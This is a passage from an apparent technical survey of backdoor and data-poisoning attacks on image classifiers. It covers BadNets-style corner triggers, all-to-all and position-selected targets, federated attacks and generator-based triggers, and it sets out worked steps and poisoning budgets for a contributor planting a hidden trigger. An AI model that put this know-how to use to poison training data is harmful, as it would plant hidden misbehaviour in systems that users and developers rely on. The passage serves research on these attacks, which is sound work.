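2. They pick 500 of their 900 pictures that do not show birds, at random.
3. In each of the 500, they turn the 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner white. Every pixel has three colour values, so this changes 27 of the picture's 3,072 numbers.
4. They label all 500 as "bird".
5. They hand in their 1,000 pictures. The developer merges these with everyone else's and trains a network as usual.
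6. The experimenter, who plays both roles, measures clean accuracy and the attack success rate on test pictures.

The poisoning rate is 1%, as in the first section's example, although half of this contributor's pictures are mislabelled. The "bird" class now has 5,500 pictures, of which 500 (9.1%) show something else, so anyone looking through it would come across a mislabelled picture about once in every eleven. If the contributor stamped and relabelled all 900 of their other pictures, the poisoning rate would rise to 1.8% and the mislabelled share of the class to 15.3% (900 / 5,900).

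In a clean-label attack, no picture changes class, so the percentages work out a little differently. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents such an attack, describes 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures as 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. The dirty-label attack can also work with far fewer pictures. The 75 that were enough for Turner and colleagues would be 7.5% of this contributor's share and 1.5% of the "bird" class.

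In step 5, the network gets a large error on a picture of a truck labelled "bird". It could reduce such errors by memorizing 500 separate exceptions, but a single rule, that a white corner means "bird", fits all of them. Turner and colleagues found evidence of such a shortcut in their clean-label attack. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned pictures was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When they removed the stamp from the same pictures, the loss stayed high, so the network was relying heavily on the stamp.

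*STRIP* reports a real experiment close to this example. Gao and colleagues stamped a square on 600 of 50,000 MNIST training images (1.2%), labelled them all 7, and trained a neural network. It classified 98.86% of clean images correctly and labelled 99.86% of stamped ones as 7. (The paper says 44,000 clean images remained, which is inconsistent with a total of 50,000, but the poisoning rate would still be only 1.3%.) Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so roughly one in ten images labelled 7 had the wrong label. *STRIP* assumes an attacker with access to the whole training set, but a contributor with enough digits of their own could have prepared the same 600 images.

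### Ninety pairs of digits

Gu and colleagues started with a standard MNIST network, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, that classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They tried 90 attacks, one for each combination of a source digit i and a different target digit j. In each attack, they wanted the network to classify a stamped i as a j. They selected training images at random, added stamped copies with the false label to the training set alongside the originals, and retrained the network.

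With the single-pixel trigger, the backdoored network's error on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the ordinary network's to 0.17 points above it, or from five fewer mistakes to 17 more per 10,000 images. At most 0.09% of stamped images failed to receive the target label, and that highest rate came from the attack that turned a 1 into a 5.

The standard MNIST test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1, so an error of 0.09% would be a single failure. Every other digit has fewer test images, so one failure would give a slightly higher percentage. If Gu and colleagues measured the error on that set, the other 89 attacks must have worked on every stamped image.

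The results cover one source digit at a time. Later authors usually want a stamp that works on pictures from every other class, which is the version in the worked example. Wang and colleagues tested this on neural networks with their white squares:

| Pictures | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
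| German traffic signs | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| YouTube faces, 1,283 people | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Portraits, 65 people | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

These success rates are high partly because Wang and colleagues adjusted the share of poisoned pictures, between 10% and 20%, to get a success rate above 95% while keeping accuracy high. The results show that such a backdoor is possible in all four settings, but not the smallest share of poisoned pictures it requires.

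*BadNets* does not settle that question either. In its digit experiments, the error on stamped images fell as the poisoned share grew, while the error on clean images rose. Gu and colleagues note that the attack succeeded even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned, though that is a large share by later standards. Turner and colleagues remark that the original work did not closely study how many poisoned examples were necessary.

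### Stickers on stop signs

For the road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used a larger network that first finds the signs in a photograph and then sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 photographs, with a box marked around each sign. They used the boxes to place and scale the trigger on the sign, but could not correct for the angle of the camera. They wanted the network to make a dangerous mistake and classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

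| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary network | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked more than nine times out of ten. Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the networks would pass a validation test. That is fair for the yellow square and the flower, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs. A customer who checked each type of sign separately would have reason to ask questions, even if they did not suspect a backdoor. (Some of the loss could also be ordinary variation between training runs.)

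Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger added digitally to training pictures can therefore work on a real object, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often it would work in other light or from other angles.

### What the network learns to detect

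A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the picture. A filter responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it resembles the grid. The first layer of the digit network has 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels. Gu and colleagues plotted these filters for a variant of the attack with ten target labels, described in the next section, and found some that appeared to recognize only the trigger. Because a filter responds the same way wherever its pattern appears, later layers have to detect that the bright pixel is in the corner.

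Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. Early layers in such networks tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes, and the network may build its trigger detector in the same way. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They edited the weights of these neurons in the retraining experiment.

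The plots of filters and average activity show which parts of a network are associated with the trigger, but not whether the backdoor depends on them. To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer of their networks by how differently they responded to clean and triggered pictures. They kept the top 1% and set the rest to zero, and the attack still worked.

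The network does not necessarily learn the exact square. Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest mark that would activate each backdoor. The marks they found covered the equivalent of 12 pixels instead of 16 for the digits, and 171 instead of 576 for the portraits. These marks were in the same corner as the original square, but some pixels were missing, and on colour pictures many of the remaining pixels were not white.

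Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe what the trigger does in terms of a direction. At a chosen layer, the network represents each picture as a list of numbers, its features. Abad and colleagues take the average features μ of a set of clean pictures and of the same pictures with the trigger, and compute

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

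This gives the direction d in which the trigger moves the features. The network's final layer uses a table of weights W to turn features into a score for each label, so W · d shows how a step in that direction changes the scores. In their experiments on four attacks, including BadNets, the target label's score rose a lot and the others barely changed. Other patterns that push the features the same way can also activate the backdoor, even if they look quite different from the original trigger.

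### A white square without a neural network

In March 2026, Khan and Abusaqer presented the small replication on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST described in the first section. It used a 3 × 3 white square but no neural networks. The table adds the 5% and 10% poisoning rates and the Fashion-MNIST results to the figures in that section. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate.

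| Dataset and model | Accuracy, no poison | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% / 98.56% | 89.80% / 98.89% | 89.80% / 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 83.30% / 99.61% | 84.15% / 99.56% | 82.85% / 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% / 100% | 94.45% / 100% | 94.25% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30% / 96.67% | 82.50% / 98.83% | 82.00% / 98.67% |
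| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 76.15% / 99.28% | 76.40% / 99.50% | 73.35% / 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.55% / 99.22% | 83.85% / 100% | 84.45% / 100% |

The backdoor worked in all 18 runs, and adding more poison hardly improved it. The biggest change was for logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, where the number of stamped test images not classified as the target label fell from 60 out of 1,800 at the 5% rate to 21 at 10%. The model lost less than 1.2 points of clean accuracy in every run except the one with the 3.3-point loss mentioned earlier.

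Even logistic regression learns the backdoor well, though it only multiplies each pixel by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The corner pixels of clean digits are always dark, so their weights don't affect how the model classifies those digits, and training can fit them entirely to the trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer rescaled the pixels for the two linear models, which probably helped the attack too. They subtracted each pixel's average across the training set and divided by its standard deviation. A pixel that is white in 5% of the images and black in the rest has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. White then becomes (1 − 0.05) / 0.22, or about 4.4 standard deviations above average, in each of the trigger's nine pixels. At 20%, the same calculation gives only 2. The trigger's rescaled values are therefore larger when fewer images are poisoned, which may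 be one reason why 5% worked about as well as 20%.

Even the lowest of these rates is high for a single contributor. Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 400, 800 or 1,600 of their 8,000 training images, and each class started with about 800. A third of the images labelled 0 therefore had the wrong label at the 5% rate, half at 10% and two thirds at 20%, compared with 9% in the worked example. A developer who looked at a handful of the images labelled 0 would notice the errors.

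All 18 runs used the same random seed, which fixes choices such as which images to poison, so they do not show how much the results would vary with other seeds. Wu and colleagues report that success rates often vary widely when researchers repeat an attack with a new random selection of images. In their own tests on neural networks, the method of selecting images made a difference at a poisoning rate of 1%, but mostly not at 10%. The near-perfect success rates in the replication would therefore probably hold with other seeds. The 3.3-point loss of accuracy is less certain because it appeared in only one run.

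## From one target label to many: the trigger's position as a selector, 2017 to 2020

An attacker who uses a corner square and one false label can get a single outcome, such as "bird". In 2017, Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all attack, which targets all ten digit labels. The same mark makes the network return the digit after the one in the picture, so a marked 3 is read as a 4 and a marked 4 as a 5.

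They used the same MNIST network as in their other digit experiments, but labeled each stamped copy of digit i as i + 1. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the ordinary network. On stamped images, it failed to return the next digit 0.56% of the time, while the attacks with one source digit and one target failed at most 0.09% of the time.

The higher error makes sense, because the network cannot return the next digit without recognizing the one in the picture. The digit 9 was the hardest for the ordinary network (1.19% error) and also gave the most errors when stamped (0.99%). A network that misreads an image without the mark will probably misread it with the mark too, so accuracy on unmarked images roughly limits how often an all-to-all attack can succeed.

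### Ten targets without a choice

The attacker still has no say in the outcome for a given picture. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, write the rule as a function of the true label y, where K is the number of classes:

G(y) = (y + 1) mod K

When the trigger shifts each true label y to y + 1, the picture determines the target label. An attacker with a picture of a 3 can only get a 4, and needs a picture of a 7 to get an 8. At an office door with face recognition, an intruder could pass as only one colleague, because they cannot change their face.

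Hou and colleagues therefore list this attack as single-target, while Wang, Tian and colleagues count it as multi-target. Both descriptions are fair, because the attack has ten target labels in total but only one for each picture.

Gu and colleagues also built a backdoor that causes several different errors, though the attacker can't choose which one occurs. This might be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to misread the sign. They gave road signs with a yellow square a random wrong label. The trained network classified only 1.3% of such signs correctly, and its average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.

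All-to-all attacks are also harder to plant with few poisoned images. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested a 3 × 3 white square on CIFAR-10, poisoning 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target label, 50.7% with five, and 43.8% with the all-to-all rule.

They improved on this by choosing the targets more carefully. They first train a stand-in network on the original training set and average its features over each class, which gives every class i a position Pᵢ. The distance between two classes is

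d(i, j) = ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖

They group similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and send each group to a class far from it. This gives the network an easier boundary to learn, and the target's features interfere less with the source's. With five target labels, the success rate at 0.2% rose from 50.7% to 73.0%. With ten, each class is its own group, so only the choice of target can help. One set of pairs they found swaps planes with dogs, cars with deer, birds with trucks, and cats with ships. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and only four kinds of vehicle, so the remaining two animals, frogs and horses, swap with each other.

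This attacker needs to know which classes look alike. Changing the stand-in network's architecture and optimizer had little effect, but the experiments did not vary its training data. A contributor who holds only a small share of the data could probably still guess well which classes are similar, since anyone can see that cats resemble dogs.

### Three reasons to use several positions

To choose freely among target labels, the attacker has to encode the choice in the trigger itself, and the trigger's position is an obvious way to do so. Attacks use several positions for quite different purposes, only one of which is to let the attacker choose the label.

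| Purpose | Rule the network learns | Labels the attacker can reach from one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | A mark at any of these positions means "bird" | One |
| Selection | A mark in the top left means "bird", a mark in the top right means "truck" | As many as there are regions |
| Combination | Marks at several positions together mean "bird" | One |

Tolerance helps when the attacker cannot control exactly where the mark will appear, as with a sticker photographed from different distances. Requiring a combination of marks makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident, because one mark alone is not supposed to trigger it.

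In 2020, Xue and colleagues introduced N-to-One, an attack that combines N marks and needs all of them to be present. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related version that uses colour channels instead of positions. The attacker makes three copies of each chosen picture and hides a faint pattern in the red values of one, the green values of another and the blue values of the third. The attacker then gives all three copies the same false label.

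### One trigger spread among several attackers

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, divided the pieces of a trigger among several attackers. They studied federated learning, in which participants share only weights with a central server, much as in the setting of Shen and colleagues. The server averages the changes:

G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the shared weights, Lᵢ the weights that participant i sends back, n the number of participants in the round and η the server's step size. In the ordinary attack, malicious participants all stamp the complete trigger. In the distributed version, each of four attackers stamps only one of the trigger's four parts, and all four use the same target label. The tester uses the complete trigger, which no training picture contained.

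The complete trigger worked better than any of its parts. In one example, the model still read a handwritten 4 as a 4 when any single part was added, but read it as a 2, the target label, when all four parts were present. Presumably each part raises the target label's score a little, and only all four together raise it above the score for 4. The backdoor also lasted longer than the ordinary version. On MNIST, it still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attackers had stopped, compared with 21%.

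The attack did poorly on all three image datasets when the four parts were in the four corners. Xie and colleagues suggest that the parts were too far apart for the network to recognize as one pattern, since convolution combines nearby pixels. Turner and colleagues' four-corner stamp did not have this problem because each poisoned picture contained all four marks.

The centre of the image was also a poor place for the trigger, because the object is usually there. For MNIST, Xie and colleagues report 91.57% after 40 rounds with the trigger in the top-left corner and 1.45% with it in the centre. These figures are probably attack success rates. The paper calls them accuracy on the main task, but 1.45% would be far below chance for ten digits.

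These attackers have more power than a data contributor because they control their own local training. In the image experiments where each attacked only once, they multiplied their changes by 100 to outweigh everyone else's. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled up their changes did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data.

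Feng and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack that gives each participant a different combination of parts. Nine parts make 2⁹ − 2 = 510 combinations, excluding the empty and complete ones, so the attacker would need 510 participants. Their own method samples from these combinations and can work with as few as nine participants, which would account for the 98.2% reduction they report. It also searches each picture for the position where the trigger makes the picture's features most similar to the target class, rather than using a fixed corner.

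### Position as the only signal

Salem and colleagues turned position into a selector in 2020. Their Random Backdoor gives each target label ℓᵢ its own set of allowed positions Kᵢ, and no position may belong to two sets:

Kᵢ ∩ Kⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

To make a triggered picture, the attacker

1. chooses the target label ℓᵢ;
2. picks a position κ at random from Kᵢ;
3. fills a small square with noise, drawing each value evenly from the range 0 to 1;
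4. puts the square at κ, replacing what was there.

The attack works if f(x with noise t at κ) = ℓᵢ for every picture x, every t and every κ in Kᵢ. Each square contains fresh noise, drawn in the same way for every label, so the network can identify the target only from the square's position. Salem and colleagues varied the content and the position because many defences are designed for a fixed pattern in a fixed place.

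They divide the picture evenly into regions, one per label, and let the square move up and down within its region. Any other layout works if the labels' sets of positions do not overlap.

They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For CelebA they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, smiling, mouth slightly open) into eight classes. Every label in each dataset was a target, and they stamped every test picture once for each label.

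| Dataset | Target labels | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, Random Backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99% | 98% | about 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.4% | 92% | about 100% |
| CelebA | 8 | 70% | about 72% | about 100% |

The attacker could therefore make the network give any picture any label, and the network lost at most about a percentage point of accuracy. Salem and colleagues think the noise squares improved accuracy on CelebA by discouraging the network from memorizing its training examples. But they trained on only 10,000 portraits, and the two-point gain could also be ordinary variation between runs.

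Salem and colleagues write that they used "four possible locations" for the set K, but four are too few to give each of the ten labels its own position. Their example pictures show the squares for different labels at different places, so there must have been more than four positions when all labels were targets. Perhaps each label had four positions in its own region, or perhaps the four apply only to the version with one target label, which they also tested.

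A more important limitation is that Salem and colleagues controlled the training. They added the clean and backdoor losses together and could draw new noise and a new position each time they stamped a picture, whereas a contributor must choose one noise pattern and one position for each poisoned picture before submitting it. They state that Random Backdoor works by poisoning alone. This is plausible, because the attack changes only pictures and labels, but they give no success rate under that restriction.

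### How a network with shared filters can tell positions apart

A convolutional filter responds to a mark in the same way wherever the mark is, so it may not be obvious how the trigger's position can select a label.

The response appears at a different place in the layer's output, however. The output is itself a grid, and when the mark moves, so does the response. The digit network of Gu and colleagues shrinks this grid in steps:

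| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Picture | 28 × 28 |
| 16 filters of 5 × 5 | 16 grids of 24 × 24 |
| Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks | 16 grids of 12 × 12 |
| 32 filters of 5 × 5 | 32 grids of 8 × 8 |
| Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks | 32 grids of 4 × 4 |
| Fully connected layer | 512 numbers |
| Fully connected layer | 10 scores |

The last grids have 4 × 4 cells each. Each cell depends on a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and neighbouring blocks start four pixels apart. The top-left pixel of the picture therefore affects only the top-left cell of each grid, and the bottom-right pixel affects only the bottom-right cell. The fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every grid, so it can link a response in the top-left cell to one label and the same response in the bottom-right cell to another.

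Marks near the middle are harder to tell apart. A pixel near the centre lies in all 16 blocks and affects every cell to some extent. The network can still use differences in how strongly the cells respond, but these differences are smaller between two nearby positions than between two corners.

Many newer networks, such as ResNets, average the last grid over all its cells before computing the scores. This averaging removes the location of each response, so the trigger's position can affect the scores only by changing the kind of response in earlier layers. This is possible because these networks surround the picture and each later grid with zeros, which makes a filter respond differently near an edge. Further layers spread this effect inwards.

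### Moving the mark after training

If the network learns a position, the backdoor should fail when the mark moves. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. They put a 3 × 3 black and grey square at one position in a quarter of the training pictures and gave all these pictures the same target label. The attack succeeded on every test picture with the square in that position, but on fewer than half when they moved the square by two or three pixels. The full settings are in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer version of the paper.

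The square appeared in only one place in this experiment's training data, so the data did not determine how the network should classify an image with the square elsewhere. In Random Backdoor, the same kind of square has different labels in different regions, so the network learns from the examples to distinguish between positions.

Li and colleagues then changed whole pictures before the network classified them, either mirroring them or shrinking them slightly and randomly padding them back to size. They tried this on the corner square and on the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which puts marks in all four corners. Each pair of figures gives the success rates for two types of network, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

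| Change to the test picture | Mark in one corner | Marks in four corners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 95.6% / 98.7% |
| Mirror flip | 1.1% / 0.8% | 95.7% / 98.8% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | 22.7% / 14.9% | 67.1% / 24.2% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 1.6% / 1.5% | 3.7% / 4.8% |

A flip moves a single mark to the opposite corner, where it no longer works, but leaves a symmetrical arrangement of marks unchanged. Flipping and shrinking test the effect of position less directly than moving the square alone, because flipping also mirrors the pattern inside the square and shrinking blurs it. Shrinking by four pixels also lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%.

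The attacker can respond by training the network to recognize the trigger even when the picture is altered. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned training pictures, the corner-square attack succeeded 100% of the time against every change in the table. It also worked on printed pictures photographed from near and far, where the attack without these random changes failed.

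An attacker who uses position as a selector cannot simply adopt this remedy. Random movement trains the network to treat a mark the same way wherever it appears, but a selector needs the network's response to depend on the mark's position. The attacker can allow some movement within each region, as Salem and colleagues do, but the regions become smaller as the number of target labels grows.

### Ten regions on a 32 × 32 picture

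An invented example shows how much this matters. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, number its pixel columns and rows from 0 to 31, and divide it into ten regions, one for each label from 0 to 9:

```
pixel columns   1–6   7–12  13–18  19–24  25–30
rows  0–15       0      1      2      3      4
rows 16–31       5      6      7      8      9
```

The mark is a white 4 × 4 pixel square, centered horizontally in the region. It covers columns 2 to 5 for label 0, columns 8 to 11 for label 1, and so on. It can be at any height within the region.

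The attacker poisons 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 2%. They take 100 pictures from each class and give each one a false label and a mark in the region matching that label, so that each label receives 100 poisoned pictures. Every class still has 5,000 pictures, so counting them doesn't reveal the attack. Only 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, whereas in the single-label example, half as many poisoned pictures made 9.1% of the "bird" class wrong. However, the network gets only 100 examples of each rule, compared with 500 in the single-label example.

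Many developers mirror each training picture half the time. When a picture is mirrored, the mark for label 0 moves from columns 2–5 to columns 26–29, where the mark for label 4 belongs. The marks for labels 1 and 3 also swap places, as do those for 5 and 9, and for 6 and 8. The marks for labels 2 and 7 are unaffected because they are on the centre line.

In each pass through the training data, the network therefore finds about 50 marks in region 0 that mean 0 and about 50 that mean 4. A white square looks the same in a mirror, so the network cannot tell these apart and will be right about half the time. The expected success rate is

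(8 × 50% + 2 × 100%) / 10 = 60%

If the developer trains without flips but mirrors every picture before classifying it, the attack fails completely for eight of the ten target labels, and its success rate is 20%.

The random crops described earlier shift the picture up to four pixels left or right. Marks for neighbouring labels are six pixels apart, so a three-pixel shift leaves a mark halfway between its own position and its neighbour's, and a four-pixel shift leaves it closer to its neighbour's.

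For a label in one of the three inner columns, two of the nine possible shifts are misleading and two are ambiguous. In each pass, about 22 of its 100 pictures would indicate the wrong label, 22 would be ambiguous and 56 would still be closest to the right place. For a label in an outer column, only about 11 would be misleading, because a shift towards the edge cuts off part of the mark without moving it into another region. Vertical shifts rarely matter because the regions are so tall. Most examples still support the right rule, so crops should do less damage here than flips.

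The attacker could avoid the problem with flips by stacking all ten labels on the centre line, but each label would then have only three pixels of height, and a two-pixel shift would be enough to confuse them. A symmetrical design with five horizontal bands also withstands flips and gives each position about twice the height. Each band can hold one of two signals, either a single mark in the centre or a pair of marks at equal distances from the left and right edges.

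| Layout | Labels that a flip confuses | Misleading crops, inner labels | Misleading crops, outer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five columns, two rows | 8 of 10 | 22% | 11% |
| Ten positions on the centre line | none | 67% | 33% |
| Five bands, central mark or symmetrical pair | none | 22% | 11% |

These figures come from geometry alone, and a real network could do better or worse. Salem and colleagues tested flips and crops on Random Backdoor, but only with a single target label. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell to 93.4% when they mirrored the test pictures and to 89.2% when they cropped them. With one target label, a mark that moves to another allowed position still indicates the right label. A flip should do the most harm when the mark's position selects among several labels, which they did not test.

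### Selecting by brightness, colour or pattern

Brightness can select the label instead of position, as in the One-to-N attack, which Xue and colleagues also introduced in 2020. The mark stays in one place, and a dim square might mean "bird", a brighter one "truck" and a white one "ship". Wang, Tian and colleagues, who repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with up to ten target labels, describe it as essentially several single-target attacks in one network. That description also fits attacks that select the label by position. In both cases the network can output the target label without identifying the object in the picture, which it cannot do in an all-to-all attack.

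In a One-to-N attack, a change in brightness can turn the mark for one label into the mark for another, whether the change comes from the developer's data augmentation or from the light in front of a camera. A flip or a crop only moves the mark. The brightness levels also have to be far enough apart. *Rethinking the Trigger* found that darkening the grey pixels of a trained trigger sharply lowered its success rate, but brightening them made no difference. A network trained on one brightness therefore responds to brighter marks as the same trigger, and the attacker needs poisoned examples at every level to train it to distinguish them.

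*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* uses the colour channel, instead of the trigger's position, to select the target label. A pattern hidden in the red values selects one label, in the green values another and in the blue values a third, so an ordinary colour picture allows only three target labels.

Salem and colleagues also found a way for different labels to share the same trigger positions. Their conditional Backdoor Generating Network, or c-BaN, is a second neural network that generates the triggers. It takes a target label and a list of random numbers, and returns a small pattern for that label. The random numbers make the pattern vary from one use to the next.

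The attacker trains both networks together. In each step, the generator makes patterns, the attacker stamps them on pictures at random positions, and the classifier labels the results. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors on clean and stamped pictures, and the generator to reduce the classifier's errors on stamped ones. The generator therefore learns to make patterns that the classifier can easily tell apart.

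With all labels as targets, c-BaN succeeded almost every time and kept clean accuracy at 92% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST. All the labels shared four trigger positions, and eight or sixteen worked just as well. When Salem and colleagues allowed every possible position, both clean accuracy and the success rate dropped significantly. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 pixel trigger worked perfectly, while smaller ones were harder for the network to learn and reduced its clean accuracy.

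Because the labels share positions, mirroring an image should harm the attack less than in the ten-region example. Mirroring the CIFAR-10 test images lowered c-BaN's success rate to 88.6%, and cropping them lowered it to 73.2%. Training with these changes made little difference to either rate.

A data contributor cannot carry out joint training, so Salem and colleagues also tried the attack with poisoned data alone. They trained the generator on CIFAR-10 in advance, converted its colour patterns to greyscale, stamped them on MNIST digits and trained a new network on the result. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with no further loss of clean accuracy. They put the necessary poisoning rate at about 10%, compared with 30% for joint training. That would be 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, six times as many as in the ten-region example.

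## Reaching every class by poisoned data alone, 2022 to 2025

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, imagine an intruder who plants a backdoor in a company's face-recognition system to pass as an employee named Bob. The backdoor stops working if Bob leaves and the company deletes his data. An intruder with a backdoor for every employee could still pass as someone else, such as Alice.

In 2020, Salem and colleagues made a network send any picture to any of ten labels, but they controlled the training. From 2022 on, researchers tried to do the same with poisoned data alone. One difficulty is the amount of poisoned data required, because every extra target label may need its own false examples.

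### Marksman: free choice, with control of training

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker choose any label for any picture, using triggers too faint to see. A second network, the generator g, takes a picture x and the wanted label c and returns a pattern to add to the picture:

τ(c, x) = x + g(c, x), where no pixel changes by more than ε = 0.05

The attacker trains the two networks together, as Salem and colleagues did with c-BaN. The attacker gives the classifier the improved generator only once per pass through the data, because constant changes slowed the classifier's training.

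With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on both.

A contributor cannot repeat this procedure, because improving the generator requires the classifier's weights during training, and a contributor hands in their pictures before training starts. The attacker in Marksman can also show the network the same picture many times with different triggers and labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, point out how much this helps the attacker. If the attacker poisons a random 10% of the pictures in each of 100 passes, the chance that a given picture is never poisoned is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The network therefore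 trains on nearly every picture both with and without a trigger. In a fixed dataset with the same poisoning rate, each picture appears in only one version.

An attacker could still train both networks privately, freeze the generator and use it to poison a dataset for someone else. Doan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs and reported success rates of 99.1% to 100% on newly trained classifiers, even ones with a different architecture. Huang and colleagues got only 37.5% and 32.5% on the same two datasets with 10% of the data poisoned, and less than 1% on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned.

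Doan and colleagues suspect that their triggers transfer because they resemble adversarial examples, which often fool several networks. But a classifier with no backdoor gave the target label only 0.63% of the time when Huang and colleagues added Marksman triggers to its input pictures. Doan and colleagues do not state the poisoning rate in their original test, so a higher rate there might explain the disagreement.

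### The price of one patch per class

The simplest alternative, which both groups tested as a baseline, is to give every class its own visible patch. The number of poisoned pictures per class in the table follows from the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures per class | Success, Huang and colleagues | Success, Doan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
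| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 50 | 94.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 500 | 99.6% | 48.7% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 1% | 9 | 23.6% | – |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 10% | 91 | 94.3% | 37.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1% | 5 | 0.2% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 10% | 50 | 5.0% | 0.3% |

(Huang and colleagues give the first figure as 84.4% elsewhere in the paper.)

The two groups' results differ widely, possibly because of where they put the patches. Huang and colleagues varied both the position and the pattern from class to class, while Doan and colleagues mention only different patterns. If Doan and colleagues put all their patches in the same place, the network could not use position to tell them apart. Differences in training could also have contributed.

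In both sets of results, the attack gets harder as the number of classes grows. Fifty pictures per class were enough for 94.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 5.0% on Tiny ImageNet, so the number of pictures needed per class is not constant. Tiny ImageNet is also a harder task, on which a clean network is right only 59% of the time. Doan and colleagues reached 95.1% there by poisoning half the data, but clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points.

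### Hiding pictures of the target class: M-to-N

Hou and colleagues first described their M-to-N attack in 2022 and published it in 2024. It has N target labels, each with M triggers, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. The triggers are ordinary training pictures of the target class. To make the network classify a picture of a frog as a truck, the attacker hides a faint grey picture of a truck in it. Hou and colleagues reason that a network can learn these triggers easily because they have the same kinds of features as its other training pictures.

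One network hides the trigger, a second is trained to recover it, and a third is trained to tell altered pictures from clean ones. With four target labels on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time with the second network and 11.1% without it, presumably because the first network then learned to leave the trigger out.

M-to-N spreads its hidden picture over the whole image, so the attack does not depend on position. Mirroring the test pictures left its success rate at 96.5%, compared with 57.9% for One-to-N, which selects the label by the brightness of a corner square. Ordinary JPEG compression lowered M-to-N's success rate to 47.7%, so an attacker who has to upload triggered pictures to a website that compresses them might fail about half the time.

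Hou and colleagues tested M-to-N with at most five target labels, so it does not reach every class. They put the necessary poisoning rate at about 2%, but they varied the rate only in attacks with one target label.

### Triggers that share their parts: universal backdoors

When each class has its own patch, poisoned examples for one class do not help the network learn the trigger for another. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum tried to make learning carry over between classes. According to Yin and colleagues, the trigger encodes a string of bits, and examples for one class also make the triggers for other classes easier to learn.

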